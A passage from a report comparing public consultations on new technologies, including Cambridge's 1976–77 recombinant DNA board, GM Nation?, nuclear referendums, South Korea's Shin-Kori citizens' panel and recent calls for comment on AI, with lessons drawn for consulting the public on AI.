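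The board received the NIH guidelines and a lot of material from both sides. It could hire consultants, ask to see laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. Cramer reported at the time, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, that Sullivan had given the board two months, but it ended up taking four and a half.

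In December the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important was that P3 experiments use a weakened strain of bacteria that would rarely survive outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who favoured the research, was impressed by the board, though he thought this condition stricter than necessary. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, disliked the result but credited the board with "sober judgement". Praise from both sides is probably better evidence of a fair process than unanimity, because people who spend 100 hours together may well agree for other reasons.

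The council voted 9–0 on 7 February 1977 to adopt nearly all of the recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned any experiment riskier than the board's limit. It also required universities to try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' guts, and created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the research. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed a total ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

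The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay caused by the ban at seven months. MIT had P3 laboratories ready before the ban ended, while Harvard's were still unfinished. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared further delay under the new rules and took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre.

The board's narrow assignment helped it finish but also left gaps. The members wrote that the philosophical issues were outside their assignment, and Park and Thacher regretted that nobody had looked closely at who stood to gain from the technology. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field from its early days, told The Harvard Crimson that people worried almost entirely about accidents and "completely ignored" deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism. Anyone writing the question for an AI consultation could easily make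 the same mistake.

### Did the rules attract the biotech industry?

Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology, and many people credit the hearings. WGBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists hold this view. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* says more cautiously that the board's policies helped. In a scholarly account, *Consensus from Controversy* (2008), Feldman and Lowe argue that the strictest biosafety ordinance in the country unexpectedly produced a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry.

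Scheffler has the best evidence, because he read internal documents from Biogen, the first commercial biotech firm to choose Cambridge. In January 1980 one of Biogen's investors warned that the local biohazards committee would restrict the firm's work and suggested neighbouring cities instead. The firm's American scientific advisers replied, in effect, that the laboratory had to be close to MIT or Harvard. The rules mattered when Biogen compared sites within that area. Its vice-president for finance wrote from Geneva that Cambridge had the strictest rules in the United States, but that the dispute there was over and nobody knew what the surrounding towns would do.

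Cambridge had debated recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but neighbouring Somerville had not. When the Genetics Institute, a firm founded by a Harvard professor, proposed a laboratory in Somerville, 200 residents turned up to discuss it in early 1981. An alderman asked the scientists how Somerville was supposed to feel, if the work had frightened people of their own background five years earlier. The firm gave up on the site, opened in Boston after another fight with residents, and then settled in Cambridge in 1982. That same year, nobody came to oppose Biogen's planned expansion there. Of the three cities, Cambridge was the easiest to build in, and it was the one that had already debated the technology. These are only two firms, but the comparison is a good one because the cities were neighbours facing the same technology at the same time.

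The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the rules created the industry. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and nobody seems to have noticed until Biogen pointed it out, so the firm can't have been relying on the law in force. The city's position was also less settled than Biogen had hoped. Two weeks after the firm announced its plans, the council revived the review board to write rules for manufacturing, and The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980) reported that these could be strict enough to drive Biogen away. In *The Gene-Splicers Return*, Biogen's lawyer praised the city's "degree of predictability" to McKibben (1980), presumably as part of the negotiation, while company officials hinted that they would leave if the council made trouble. A biotech industry also grew up around San Francisco at the same time, under looser rules.

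Firms wanted to be in the area because of its universities, and Cambridge's DNA regulations were part of why they chose it over the next town. The regulations became more useful later. A revised ordinance in 1981 covered private firms and made them share the cost of enforcement, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Banks lending for laboratories then began asking the city's committee for proof that a firm had its approvals. By 2024, about ninety communities around Boston had passed their own regulations. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler notes that left-wing activists and populist mayors called for such rules at first, and that the industry's lobby and property developers did so later.

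### Nanotechnology: three exercises, little effect

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, became the test case for upstream engagement, largely because campaigners and scientists wanted to avoid another row like the one over GM crops.

Greenpeace, the Guardian and research groups at Cambridge and Newcastle universities set up NanoJury UK in 2005. About 20 people from West Yorkshire, recruited at random, questioned expert witnesses at evening sessions. The jurors wanted manufacturers to put plain-English labels on products containing engineered nanoparticles, and to test the particles for safety as if they were new substances. No minister had asked for the verdict or was obliged to reply to it. The European Union later required cosmetics companies to label nano-ingredients, but there is little reason to think the jury had much influence on this rule.

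For the US National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008, academics funded by the National Science Foundation recruited 74 people in six states and asked them about using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Each state's group met for a weekend, joined the others for a series of online discussions, and met again to write its own report. Participants became less sure that the benefits of enhancement would outweigh the risks, and they generally thought that treating the sick should come before improving the healthy. The forum had some official backing, because Congress had passed a law in 2003 that called for citizens' panels on nanotechnology. But no agency was waiting for the results, and it is hard to identify anything that changed because of them.

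The French government ordered a public debate on nanotechnology in general, and the national commission for public debate planned 17 meetings around the country between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters, many of them inspired by a group from Grenoble, a centre of nanotechnology research, shouted down speakers and forced the organisers to cancel or move several meetings. Their slogan was that to participate is to accept. They had a point about the timing, because the government had already announced a €70 million investment in nanotechnology earlier in 2009. The most tangible measure to follow the debate was a compulsory register of nanomaterials, which opened in 2013, but Parliament had already committed to it in a law passed two months before the first meeting.

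Disruption on this scale also damages the evidence a consultation is meant to produce. People who might have learned something at the meetings could not hear the speakers, and the views of those who stayed away were not recorded. Choosing participants by lot and holding smaller meetings would have made the debate harder to disrupt, but would not have answered the complaint that the main decisions had already been made.

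### Mitochondrial donation: a consultation before a vote

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. By 2012 researchers in Newcastle were developing ways to move the nuclear DNA from an affected woman's egg or embryo into a donor egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child would get roughly 0.1% of its DNA from the donor, and a daughter could pass that DNA on.

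British law banned clinics from using such techniques, but since 2008 it had allowed Parliament to lift the ban through regulations, without a new act. In January 2012 ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator, to find out what the public thought. The regulator combined several methods:

- workshops in three cities, where the same people met twice
- a survey of about 1,000 people
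- two open public meetings
- a small focus group of patients
- an open questionnaire, which drew more than 1,800 responses

It also had a panel of scientists review the safety evidence separately, so the public did not have to judge whether the techniques worked.

In March 2013 the regulator reported broad support, provided regulation was strict. Responses to the open questionnaire were noticeably more hostile than those from the workshops and the survey, probably because people with firm objections to changing embryos had more reason to write in. The same thing happened in 2014, when most of the roughly 1,850 responses to the government's consultation on its draft regulations opposed them. Ministers went ahead anyway. Giving more weight to the representative methods was defensible, but it would have looked better if the regulator had said beforehand how it would weigh the different methods.

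Critics also objected to the wording. Official documents described the technique as replacing mitochondria, which makes it sound like swapping a minor part, although clinicians actually move the nucleus. The newspapers' favourite phrase, "three-parent babies", was at least as loaded against the technique.

The House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords then approved them by 280 to 48. The rules let the regulator license clinics and required its approval for each patient's treatment. It issued the first licence in 2017, and in July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births.

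### What separated the cases that affected policy

| Consultation | Decision pending | Who could act on the advice | Question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Whether to allow P3 research in the city | City council | Could this research harm public health here? | An ordinance seven weeks after the board reported |
| NanoJury UK, 2005 | None | Nobody had undertaken to | How should nanotechnology develop? | No clear effect |
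| US forum, 2008 | None | Nobody had undertaken to | How should society manage human enhancement? | No clear effect |
| French debate, 2009–10 | Little that was still open | National government | How should nanotechnology develop, and under what rules? | A register that the law had already promised |
| Mitochondrial donation, 2012–13 | Whether to lift a legal ban | Parliament | Should clinics be allowed to use these techniques? | Regulations in 2015 |

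The two consultations that led to law each had a pending decision, a body with the power to make it, and a question that could be answered with yes, no or a set of conditions. Because these features occurred together, five cases can't show which one matters most. The French case suggests that a powerful sponsor isn't enough, since the government could have acted on almost anything it heard.

In 2008 a British research council ran public workshops on which medical uses of nanotechnology it should fund, and used the answers to shape its call for research proposals. The technology was the same and the participants knew no more about it than the Yorkshire jurors had, but the council had money to allocate and had not yet decided how.

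The consultations in Cambridge and Britain may have succeeded because the public broadly agreed to what researchers wanted, with conditions, and authorities find such advice easy to follow. Cambridge offers stronger evidence that the public's answer could have changed the outcome. The council had split 5–4 over a temporary ban and its mayor wanted a permanent one, so a hostile report could well have stopped the research. In Britain, ministers were already sympathetic and overrode the hostile responses they received. Nobody knows what they would have done if workshop participants had opposed the research. This uncertainty matters for AI, because the public may want something that companies and governments do not.

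A pending decision is not always enough. Britain's GM Nation? debate of 2003 had one too, but it came after opinion had hardened.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In Cambridge, as in the AI debate, experts themselves raised the alarm and then disagreed in public. Krimsky argued afterwards that the board had shown that citizens can follow a technically complex dispute. Its members didn't have to become biologists to judge which experts had evidence and which were extrapolating, and well-informed critics helped them do it. A panel on AI could do the same, as long as it heard from people who disagree with the companies.

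Consultations on AI also need a concrete question. "How should society govern AI?" is as broad as the questions the nanotechnology panels faced. "Should a company be allowed to publish the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon?" is much closer to what the Cambridge board and the British workshops considered. Some local powers are relevant to AI too. Cambridge used its authority over public health, and a council that has to approve a data centre could similarly consult residents and impose conditions, though it would have far less influence over the models that run inside.

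An obvious difference with AI is how quickly the technology changes. Mitochondrial donation took about three years to go from the ministers' request to the vote in Parliament. An AI consultation that began at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and moved at the same pace would be reaching Parliament only now, with advice about systems that have long been superseded. Cambridge took seven and a half months from the first hearing to the ordinance, with a moratorium on the riskiest experiments for almost all of that time. The pause kept the question the same while the board worked on it. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model applies to only one company and would have covered less than a third of the board's four and a half months.

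AI companies are also far more secretive than the Cambridge laboratories were. Harvard and MIT depended on public funding, their scientists expected to publish, and the board could ask for their plans. Private firms hold much of the evidence about the most capable AI models and choose what to release. Cambridge faced a similar problem in 1980, when it realised that the NIH guidelines did not bind a private company like Biogen. "They can just tell us to go to hell," Vellucci said. The council then extended its own rules to private firms. A government that wants an informed consultation on AI may similarly have to pass a law requiring disclosure first.

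The hardest difference to overcome between AI and these earlier technologies is the number of countries involved. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their Cambridge laboratories, they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Gilbert took his work to Porton Down in England. A New York doctor who could not legally use a mitochondrial technique in the United States treated a Jordanian couple in Mexico, and their child, born in 2016, was the first reported birth from it. Local decisions were still worth making, because Cambridge's sewers were safer if a risky experiment moved to another city, and British rules protected British patients whatever happened in Mexico. Moving AI work elsewhere might protect nobody from a loss of control, because the harm could reach every country. A national consultation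 can still help decide what a government permits at home and seeks in negotiations abroad, but participants should know that it cannot settle the whole question.

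## Technologies debated after opinion had hardened

Britain held its GM Nation? debate on genetically modified (GM) crops about five years into a bitter public row. Several countries have consulted their citizens on nuclear power only after an accident had frightened them. Most of these late consultations went badly. South Korea's 2017 consultation on two partly built reactors went much better, so it is the most useful case for judging whether timing was why the others went badly.

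### Why Britain held GM Nation?

British shops sold GM tomato paste in the mid-1990s without much fuss. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* dates the change of mood to the late 1990s, when shipments of North American soya arrived with GM and conventional beans mixed. The "mad cow" crisis had just damaged trust in official assurances about food, and scientists were quarrelling in public over the safety of GM potatoes. In 1998 the government began farm-scale trials to study how growing GM crops affected wildlife. Campaigners attacked the sites and tried to destroy the crops.

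In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an official advisory body with members from several sides of the dispute, suggested a public debate. It wanted ministers to hear from the public before deciding whether farmers could grow the trial crops commercially. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in July 2002 and set up a science review and an economics review to run alongside the debate. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) lists the government's aims for the debate, which were to find out what questions ordinary people had about GM, avoid the polarisation of earlier arguments, and help people reach informed judgements.

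The government first offered £250,000 for the debate on GM crops. Eleven advisers helping to set it up called this "derisory", Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?*. Beckett then doubled the budget and moved the deadline from the end of June to the end of September 2003, according to Hagan's *UK extends GM crops debate deadline*. The independent board that ran the debate was also slow to decide the debate's purpose. Rowe and colleagues, its official evaluators, received a list of objectives only after the first preparatory workshop, and they found most of them unclear or impossible to measure.

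### Six weeks of debate

One good idea in the preparation was to use workshop discussions to choose the questions and write the briefing material. In November 2002 the organisers held eight workshops with people who had no involvement in the dispute and a ninth with people who did. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

Anyone could attend the public meetings. About 1,000 people went to six large ones, councils and other organisations hosted roughly 40 more, and local groups held an estimated 600 or so. The last figure is based on people telling the organisers they intended to hold a meeting, so the true number is unknown. At the large meetings, the organisers handed out booklets with arguments for and against GM but gave people no time to read them, according to Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*.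 Participants split into small groups, elected a moderator from among themselves and talked about whatever they liked, so the discussion was hardly deliberative.

People could also fill in a form, on paper or on the debate's website, saying whether they agreed or disagreed with 13 statements. The evaluators counted 36,553 completed forms. The campaign site GMWatch reposted parts of the steering board's report as *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). In the report, 54% of respondents never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK, and only 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

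The third part of the debate consisted of ten closed groups with 77 members in total. Recruiters chose the members to reflect a cross-section of the population and left out people who already knew a lot about GM or were involved in the dispute. The board wanted to know whether a "silent majority" thought differently from the people who had come forward.

### What the open responses got wrong

As a second check, the evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to interview a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September 2003, using statements adapted from the debate's form. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

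| Statement | Open forms | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
| GM is driven more by profit than by the public interest | 93% | 75% |
| GM crops could harm the environment | 91% | 63% |
| I would be happy to eat GM food | 8% | 28% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could make food cheaper | 14% | 45% |
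| GM crops could help the environment by needing fewer chemicals | 14% | 44% |

The forms reflected the public's worries fairly well but its hopes very poorly. Part of the gap on the risks may come from the answer options, because the survey offered "neither agree nor disagree" and the form did not. But a middle option should lower agreement in the survey on every statement, so it can't explain why four times as many people in the survey as on the forms saw benefits for developing countries.

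Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, concluded that the open responses did not fully represent British opinion, which was fragmented and often ambivalent. They recommended including a representative survey as standard in any consultation meant to measure wider public opinion. The large number of forms did not make them representative. A random sample of 36,553 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the forms differed from the survey by 20 points on eating GM food.

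Campaigners contributed to the bias. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that groups such as the National Federation of Women's Institutes had urged their members to attend, and that observers at meetings counted five opponents for every supportive or neutral person. But campaigning probably didn't fully explain the bias. The steering board checked a random sample of 200 forms for copied answers and found only three that matched. More than two-thirds of respondents had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had. People seem to have taken part mainly because they cared about GM crops, and in 2003 the people who cared most disliked them. Matching the respondents to the population by sex or age would not have removed this bias.

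The survey also raises doubts about how far opinion had hardened. MORI's *GM Food* puts opposition to GM food at 56% in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% in the weeks after the debate, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25% to 39%. The surveys differed in length and in the questions that came first, so the real fall in opposition may be smaller. In the final survey, 71% of people had never heard of the GM Nation? debate, so it can't have caused much of the fall. It looks as though campaigners and companies had hardened their positions while much of the public had not. Even at that late stage, a consultation could have reached many people who were still undecided.

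### How the 77 changed their minds

The closed groups met twice, two weeks apart. Between the meetings, members kept diaries and read about GM in the official material and anything else they could find. At the start they were mostly unsure and said they knew little. By the second meeting they were more worried about all the commonly mentioned risks, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects on health. They had become slightly more positive about medical uses and help for developing countries, but more doubtful about the other benefits. They wanted further trials and firm regulation before any GM crops went ahead, whereas most people who filled in the forms wanted a permanent ban.

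The steering board took this as evidence for one of its main conclusions, that people's attitudes harden as they engage more with GM. But 77 people is a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 points, and members of the same group influence one another. The organisers also had no similar group that did no reading, so nobody can separate the effect of learning from the effect of what people happened to find. According to Coghlan, most of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, and didn't check whether these were accurate. If the organisers had given half the groups a balanced set of papers and let the other half search for themselves, they could have learned whether people's attitudes changed because of learning itself or because of the material they found.

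The board also pointed to the forms, where the most involved respondents were the most hostile. This is weak support, because people who are already hostile have more reason to get involved.

The psychologists Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend criticised the use of the closed groups as a "control" in a letter to Nature. According to the Open University, the organisers then played down the groups' role as a control and stressed that they were useful for following how opinions developed. This retreat was sensible, and the groups did show that people without a fixed position could take in both sides of the argument within two weeks, which the open meetings mostly failed to achieve.

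### The committee's verdict and the 2004 decision

The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee investigated the debate that autumn. Its report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), called the debate innovative but "an opportunity missed", and blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". The committee also complained that the evidence arrived too late. The economic review came out a week before the debate closed, the science review three days after it closed, and the results of the farm-scale trials in October.

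Hansard (2003) records that an MP asked the government the day before the debate ended why it was closing the debate while good research was still arriving. Elliot Morley, the environment minister, answered that the country did not need "a rolling, formal public debate with no end". The debate did have to end at some point, but waiting three months for the results of trials the government had commissioned would not have made it endless. Instead, Hansard also records, an official committee agreed to hold a separate public event on the results.

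In March 2004 Beckett announced that there was no scientific case for a general ban on GM crops. The trials had found that growing GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, so the government would oppose both GM crops. GM maize had done better, and Beckett approved one variety in principle, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, arguing that the conditions made it uneconomic. No company brought a GM crop to market in Britain in the years that followed.

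Opponents of GM therefore got more or less what they wanted, but the debate doesn't deserve much credit. The distinction between maize and the other two crops came from the field trials, and Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had little influence and that ministers set policy according to other concerns. The debate may have had some effect on the details. Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision* reports that the government promised to consult on stricter labelling for organic products and on compensation for farmers whose crops became contaminated. Of the people who filled in the forms, 95% had worried about contamination.

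In any case, the government could not have done what most of those people asked. Under European law at the time, a country could not ban an approved crop merely because its citizens disliked it. In the MORI survey, 68% of people agreed that European and international law would decide the matter whether or not there was a debate. The organisers would have done better to tell participants which choices the law allowed and ask about those.

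### Referendums after nuclear accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Sweden's Social Democrats, who had been resisting a referendum on nuclear power, agreed to one within about a week. The country voted on 23 March 1980, with a turnout of about 76%.

The ballot offered three options, none of which would have kept nuclear power indefinitely. Two would have let Sweden complete and run up to twelve reactors, then retire them as the need for electricity allowed. These two received 18.9% and 39.1% of the vote, and the main difference between them was that one added public ownership. The third option, which won 38.7%, was to close the six reactors already running within ten years. Politicians could say either that 58% had voted for twelve reactors or that almost everyone had voted to give up nuclear power. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for closing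 the reactors but had dropped it by the time 2010 came, when only two of the twelve had shut. Six are still running. The vote settled the political argument for a while, but with a clearer ballot, politicians would have learned far more about what Swedes wanted.

Italians voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987, 18 months after the explosion at Chernobyl. An Italian referendum of this type can only repeal parts of existing laws, so they could not vote directly on closing the country's nuclear plants. The questions concerned the government's power to impose a site on an unwilling town, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72% and 81% voted for repeal on each question, and turnout was 65%. Governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 1990.

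By 2011 Silvio Berlusconi's government was planning new reactors in Italy, and opponents had already secured another referendum when the Fukushima disaster happened in March. Berlusconi suspended the plans and said openly that a vote so soon after the accident would rule out nuclear power for years. The vote went ahead in June anyway, and 94% of voters chose to repeal the law that allowed new plants.

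That figure overstates the agreement. The result counted only if more than half the electorate voted, so many supporters of nuclear power stayed at home, and turnout was 55%. Italians voted the same day on two questions about water services and one about legal privileges for ministers, and around 95% voted for repeal on each. Four such different questions got almost identical answers, so many voters were probably giving their opinion of Berlusconi. Fukushima surely increased the vote against nuclear power, but these results don't show by how much.

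### Japan's deliberative poll

Japan's government used better methods after Fukushima. In June 2012 it published three options for nuclear power's share of the country's electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20–25%. It then held public hearings, invited written comments and commissioned a deliberative poll.

The organisers recruited 285 people from 6,849 reached by telephone. The participants received briefing material and met in Tokyo on 4 and 5 August to discuss the options in small groups and question experts. Support for zero nuclear power was 32.6% in the telephone survey, 41.1% when participants arrived, having read the material, and 46.7% at the end of the weekend. The open call for written comments drew about 89,000 responses, and nearly nine in ten favoured zero. The gap between 47% and almost 90% resembles the one seen with the GM forms. Timing is very unlikely to explain it, because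 the same government asked about the same options in the same summer.

In September ministers announced a goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s. Business groups objected, and within days the cabinet declined to adopt the plan in full. The governing party lost an election in December, and its successor abandoned the goal. The deliberative poll was late and rushed, held about five weeks after the options were published, but it still produced a usable picture of public opinion. Its results were not binding on anyone, and a better design could not have made them so.

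### South Korea's panel on Shin-Kori

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in May 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were about 29% complete, and the builders had spent roughly 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion). The Fukushima accident and a strong earthquake near several of South Korea's reactors in September 2016 had alarmed many Koreans. Polls showed the public split almost evenly. Moon asked a citizens' panel whether to finish the reactors, promised to follow its answer, and suspended construction for three months while the panel deliberated.

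An independent committee, chaired by a former Supreme Court judge, surveyed 20,006 people and drew 500 from those willing to take part. It balanced the draw by sex, age and, unusually, opinion on the reactors, so neither side could fill the panel with its supporters. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote their own part of the briefing book and recorded lectures for members to watch at home. The two sides argued bitterly about the arrangements, and the opponents threatened to withdraw, but both stayed. In October, 471 members completed a final three-day meeting, where they heard both cases, discussed them in small groups and questioned the speakers. The exercise cost about 4.6 billion won (around £3 million), six times the GM Nation? budget.

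| When asked | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

The committee then asked members to choose one side, and 59.5% voted to finish the reactors. Moon accepted the result, although it contradicted his campaign promise, and building resumed. About 93% of members had said they would respect the outcome even if they disagreed with it.

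The panel's main effect was to help undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in much the same way as everyone else. This mostly explains why support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 57%. Among people who had an opinion in the first survey, 57% already wanted to finish them, which is close to the final 59.5%. Some members surely changed sides, but the changes largely cancelled out.

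Asked about nuclear power in general, some 53% of the panel wanted South Korea to use less, and fewer than 10% wanted it to use more. A person could consistently want less nuclear power and still support finishing the two reactors if they objected to wasting the money already spent on them. This is Collingridge's point about entrenchment, and a panel that met before construction began might well have cancelled the project. Moon also adopted the advice to reduce nuclear power, but a new president dropped that policy after the 2022 election.

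### Lateness or design?

The Korean panel shows that late consultation can succeed. It met after a foreign disaster, a local earthquake, a divisive election campaign and more than a trillion won of spending, and its members still considered both sides and gave an answer that the government followed.

The best evidence on design from Britain and Japan comes from comparing consultation methods used at the same time. People who volunteered their views on GM crops or nuclear power were far more hostile than people the organisers recruited, although both groups had lived through the same controversy. Open participation caused that difference. If Britain had held its GM Nation? debate in 1998, different people would have felt strongly enough to respond, but the response forms would still have over-represented people with strong feelings.

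Britain had already consulted the public on the same technology in 1994, before any GM food reached British shops. A panel of 16 members of the public examined plant biotechnology and gave it qualified support. The panel had no clear connection to government policy, and the Open University notes that GM Nation? repeated this fault nine years later. Consulting early did not prevent the row over GM food, which suggests that the lack of a link to policy was at least as serious a problem as the timing.

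Holding the debate late did some damage. By 2003 people distrusted the government enough that 59% of those MORI interviewed thought it had already made up its mind about GM. Political pressure also left the organisers with little time. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, reporting the main findings of the official evaluation, attributed the debate's flaws partly to its budget, timetable and political setting, and partly to a lack of expertise in designing such exercises. More time would have eased the first group of problems, but the organisers still would not have known how to recruit people or how their answers would count.

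GM Nation? came late in the public dispute but too early to use the results of the field trials, which were the most relevant evidence. A debate in the winter of 2003 would have been even later but probably better informed.

None of this shows which part of the Korean design mattered, because the panel combined a random draw, balanced briefing, a choice between two options, a government promise and a pause in construction. South Korea used a similar method in 2018 to reform university admissions, with 490 citizens and four options. Support for the two most popular options was too close to pick a winner, and the education ministry had to work out a compromise. Random selection and good briefing were evidently not enough there. A question with two answers may be much easier for a panel to settle, although a government can also use one to hide a better third choice.

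These few cases also come from countries with different laws and levels of trust, and people remember them because they were unusual. Nobody ran an early version of any of them with the same method, so they can't show how much better one would have done. None of the exercises included a comparable group that received no briefing, so some of the change in opinion in Japan and South Korea could be due to news or campaigning during those weeks.

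South Korea's timetable is still a useful guide for AI. The committee took 89 days from its launch to its report, about as long as the quick consultation in the earlier calculation, and the government could wait because it had stopped construction. After an AI accident, a government could try the same if it could halt the disputed activity for three months. Stopping work at a data centre within its borders would be fairly simple. It would have much less control over a model that a foreign company runs abroad, and none over published weights that people have already downloaded.

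## Open calls for comment and opinion polls

Governments that want the public's view on AI mostly publish a call for comment or read opinion polls, both of which cost less than a panel like South Korea's.

### How a call for comment works

Officials publish a notice that describes a plan or a problem, usually with a background paper and a list of questions. After the deadline they sort the replies, decide what to do and publish a response, which should explain what the replies changed.

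Congress created an official journal, the Federal Register, in 1935 to keep Americans informed, but they had no way to respond. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 then required agencies to let people comment before a rule took effect, as Aaronson and Moreno recount in *Lost in Translation* (2025). A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored serious objections to it. A government that asks for comments before it writes a strategy or a report usually has no duty to consider objections, and recent consultations on AI in Australia, the United States, Colombia and Canada were all of this kind.

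An open call for comment can fail at every step. People may not hear about it, the background paper may assume knowledge they lack, or the deadline may pass before they have written anything. Officials may also never say what they did with the replies, which is probably the most common failure and the easiest to fix.

### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared calls for comment in three countries that published the replies they received. In the American one, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about publishing the weights of powerful models.

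| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Published model weights | National roadmap for adopting AI |
| Time allowed | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Wait for the resulting document | Five and a half months | About four months | Six days |

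Who replied matters more than how many did, although Aaronson and Moreno stress that fewer than 1% of each country's people replied. That is a strange standard, since 1% of Americans would be more than three million comments, and a larger number would not have made the replies representative, as GM Nation? showed. Colombia heard mainly from universities, after its ministry had already consulted academics and business leaders separately. Aaronson and Moreno describe the US respondents as insiders, but it seems safer to say that they had a stake in the answer, because a third of the individuals were anonymous and some gave only a job such as "artist" or "systems engineer". The anonymous respondents strongly favoured open models.

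The background material did little to help newcomers. The NTIA supplied definitions and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia offered a discussion paper and further reading, but assumed readers already knew the basics of AI safety and governance. Colombia released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained that it was hard to find.

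Australia made the most effort to reach people. It also held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, which had 549 participants in total, slightly more than the number of written submissions. The timing may also have helped, because a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts, while the consultation was open.

Officials in the three countries also differed in how they handled the replies. Australia published an interim response that linked specific concerns to specific actions, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. It also responded to individual submissions, one of them anonymous. The head of the NTIA said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in its report showing how the comments had influenced it. Colombia's ministry told them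 it had carefully analysed and used the replies, but the final roadmap came out six days after the deadline with the same structure and content as the draft, and no changes marked.

Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless give all three governments the same rating. On a version of the IAP2 scale with two extra levels, they credit each with informing, consulting and acknowledging the public, but none with being responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which, unlike the other two, broadly kept IAP2's "Consult" promise to report how people's input influenced the decision. Many people expect little from consultations. In an OECD survey cited by Aaronson and Moreno, only 32% of people, on average, thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

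### Canada's 30 days

Canada held a much larger consultation on its new AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. The Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions. A task force of 28 experts worked alongside the consultation.

The deadline caused much of the trouble. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil-society groups and anyone with a full workload. The experts were also meant to finish within a month, but their reports did not appear until early February, and the public got no extension. OpenMedia's *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* adds that the survey had almost no questions about harms. OpenMedia, a campaign group, was one of more than 160 organisations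 and individuals who signed an open letter against the process. The critics announced a boycott and set up a People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026.

The critics' People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. The effect of its longer deadline is hard to judge because the government offered an online survey backed by a minister, while the critics asked for written submissions that no minister had promised to read. The number of replies doesn't track the deadline across countries either. Canada drew over 11,000 participants in about a month, while Australia drew 510 submissions in nine weeks. A short deadline probably affects who replies, and how carefully, more than it affects the number of replies.

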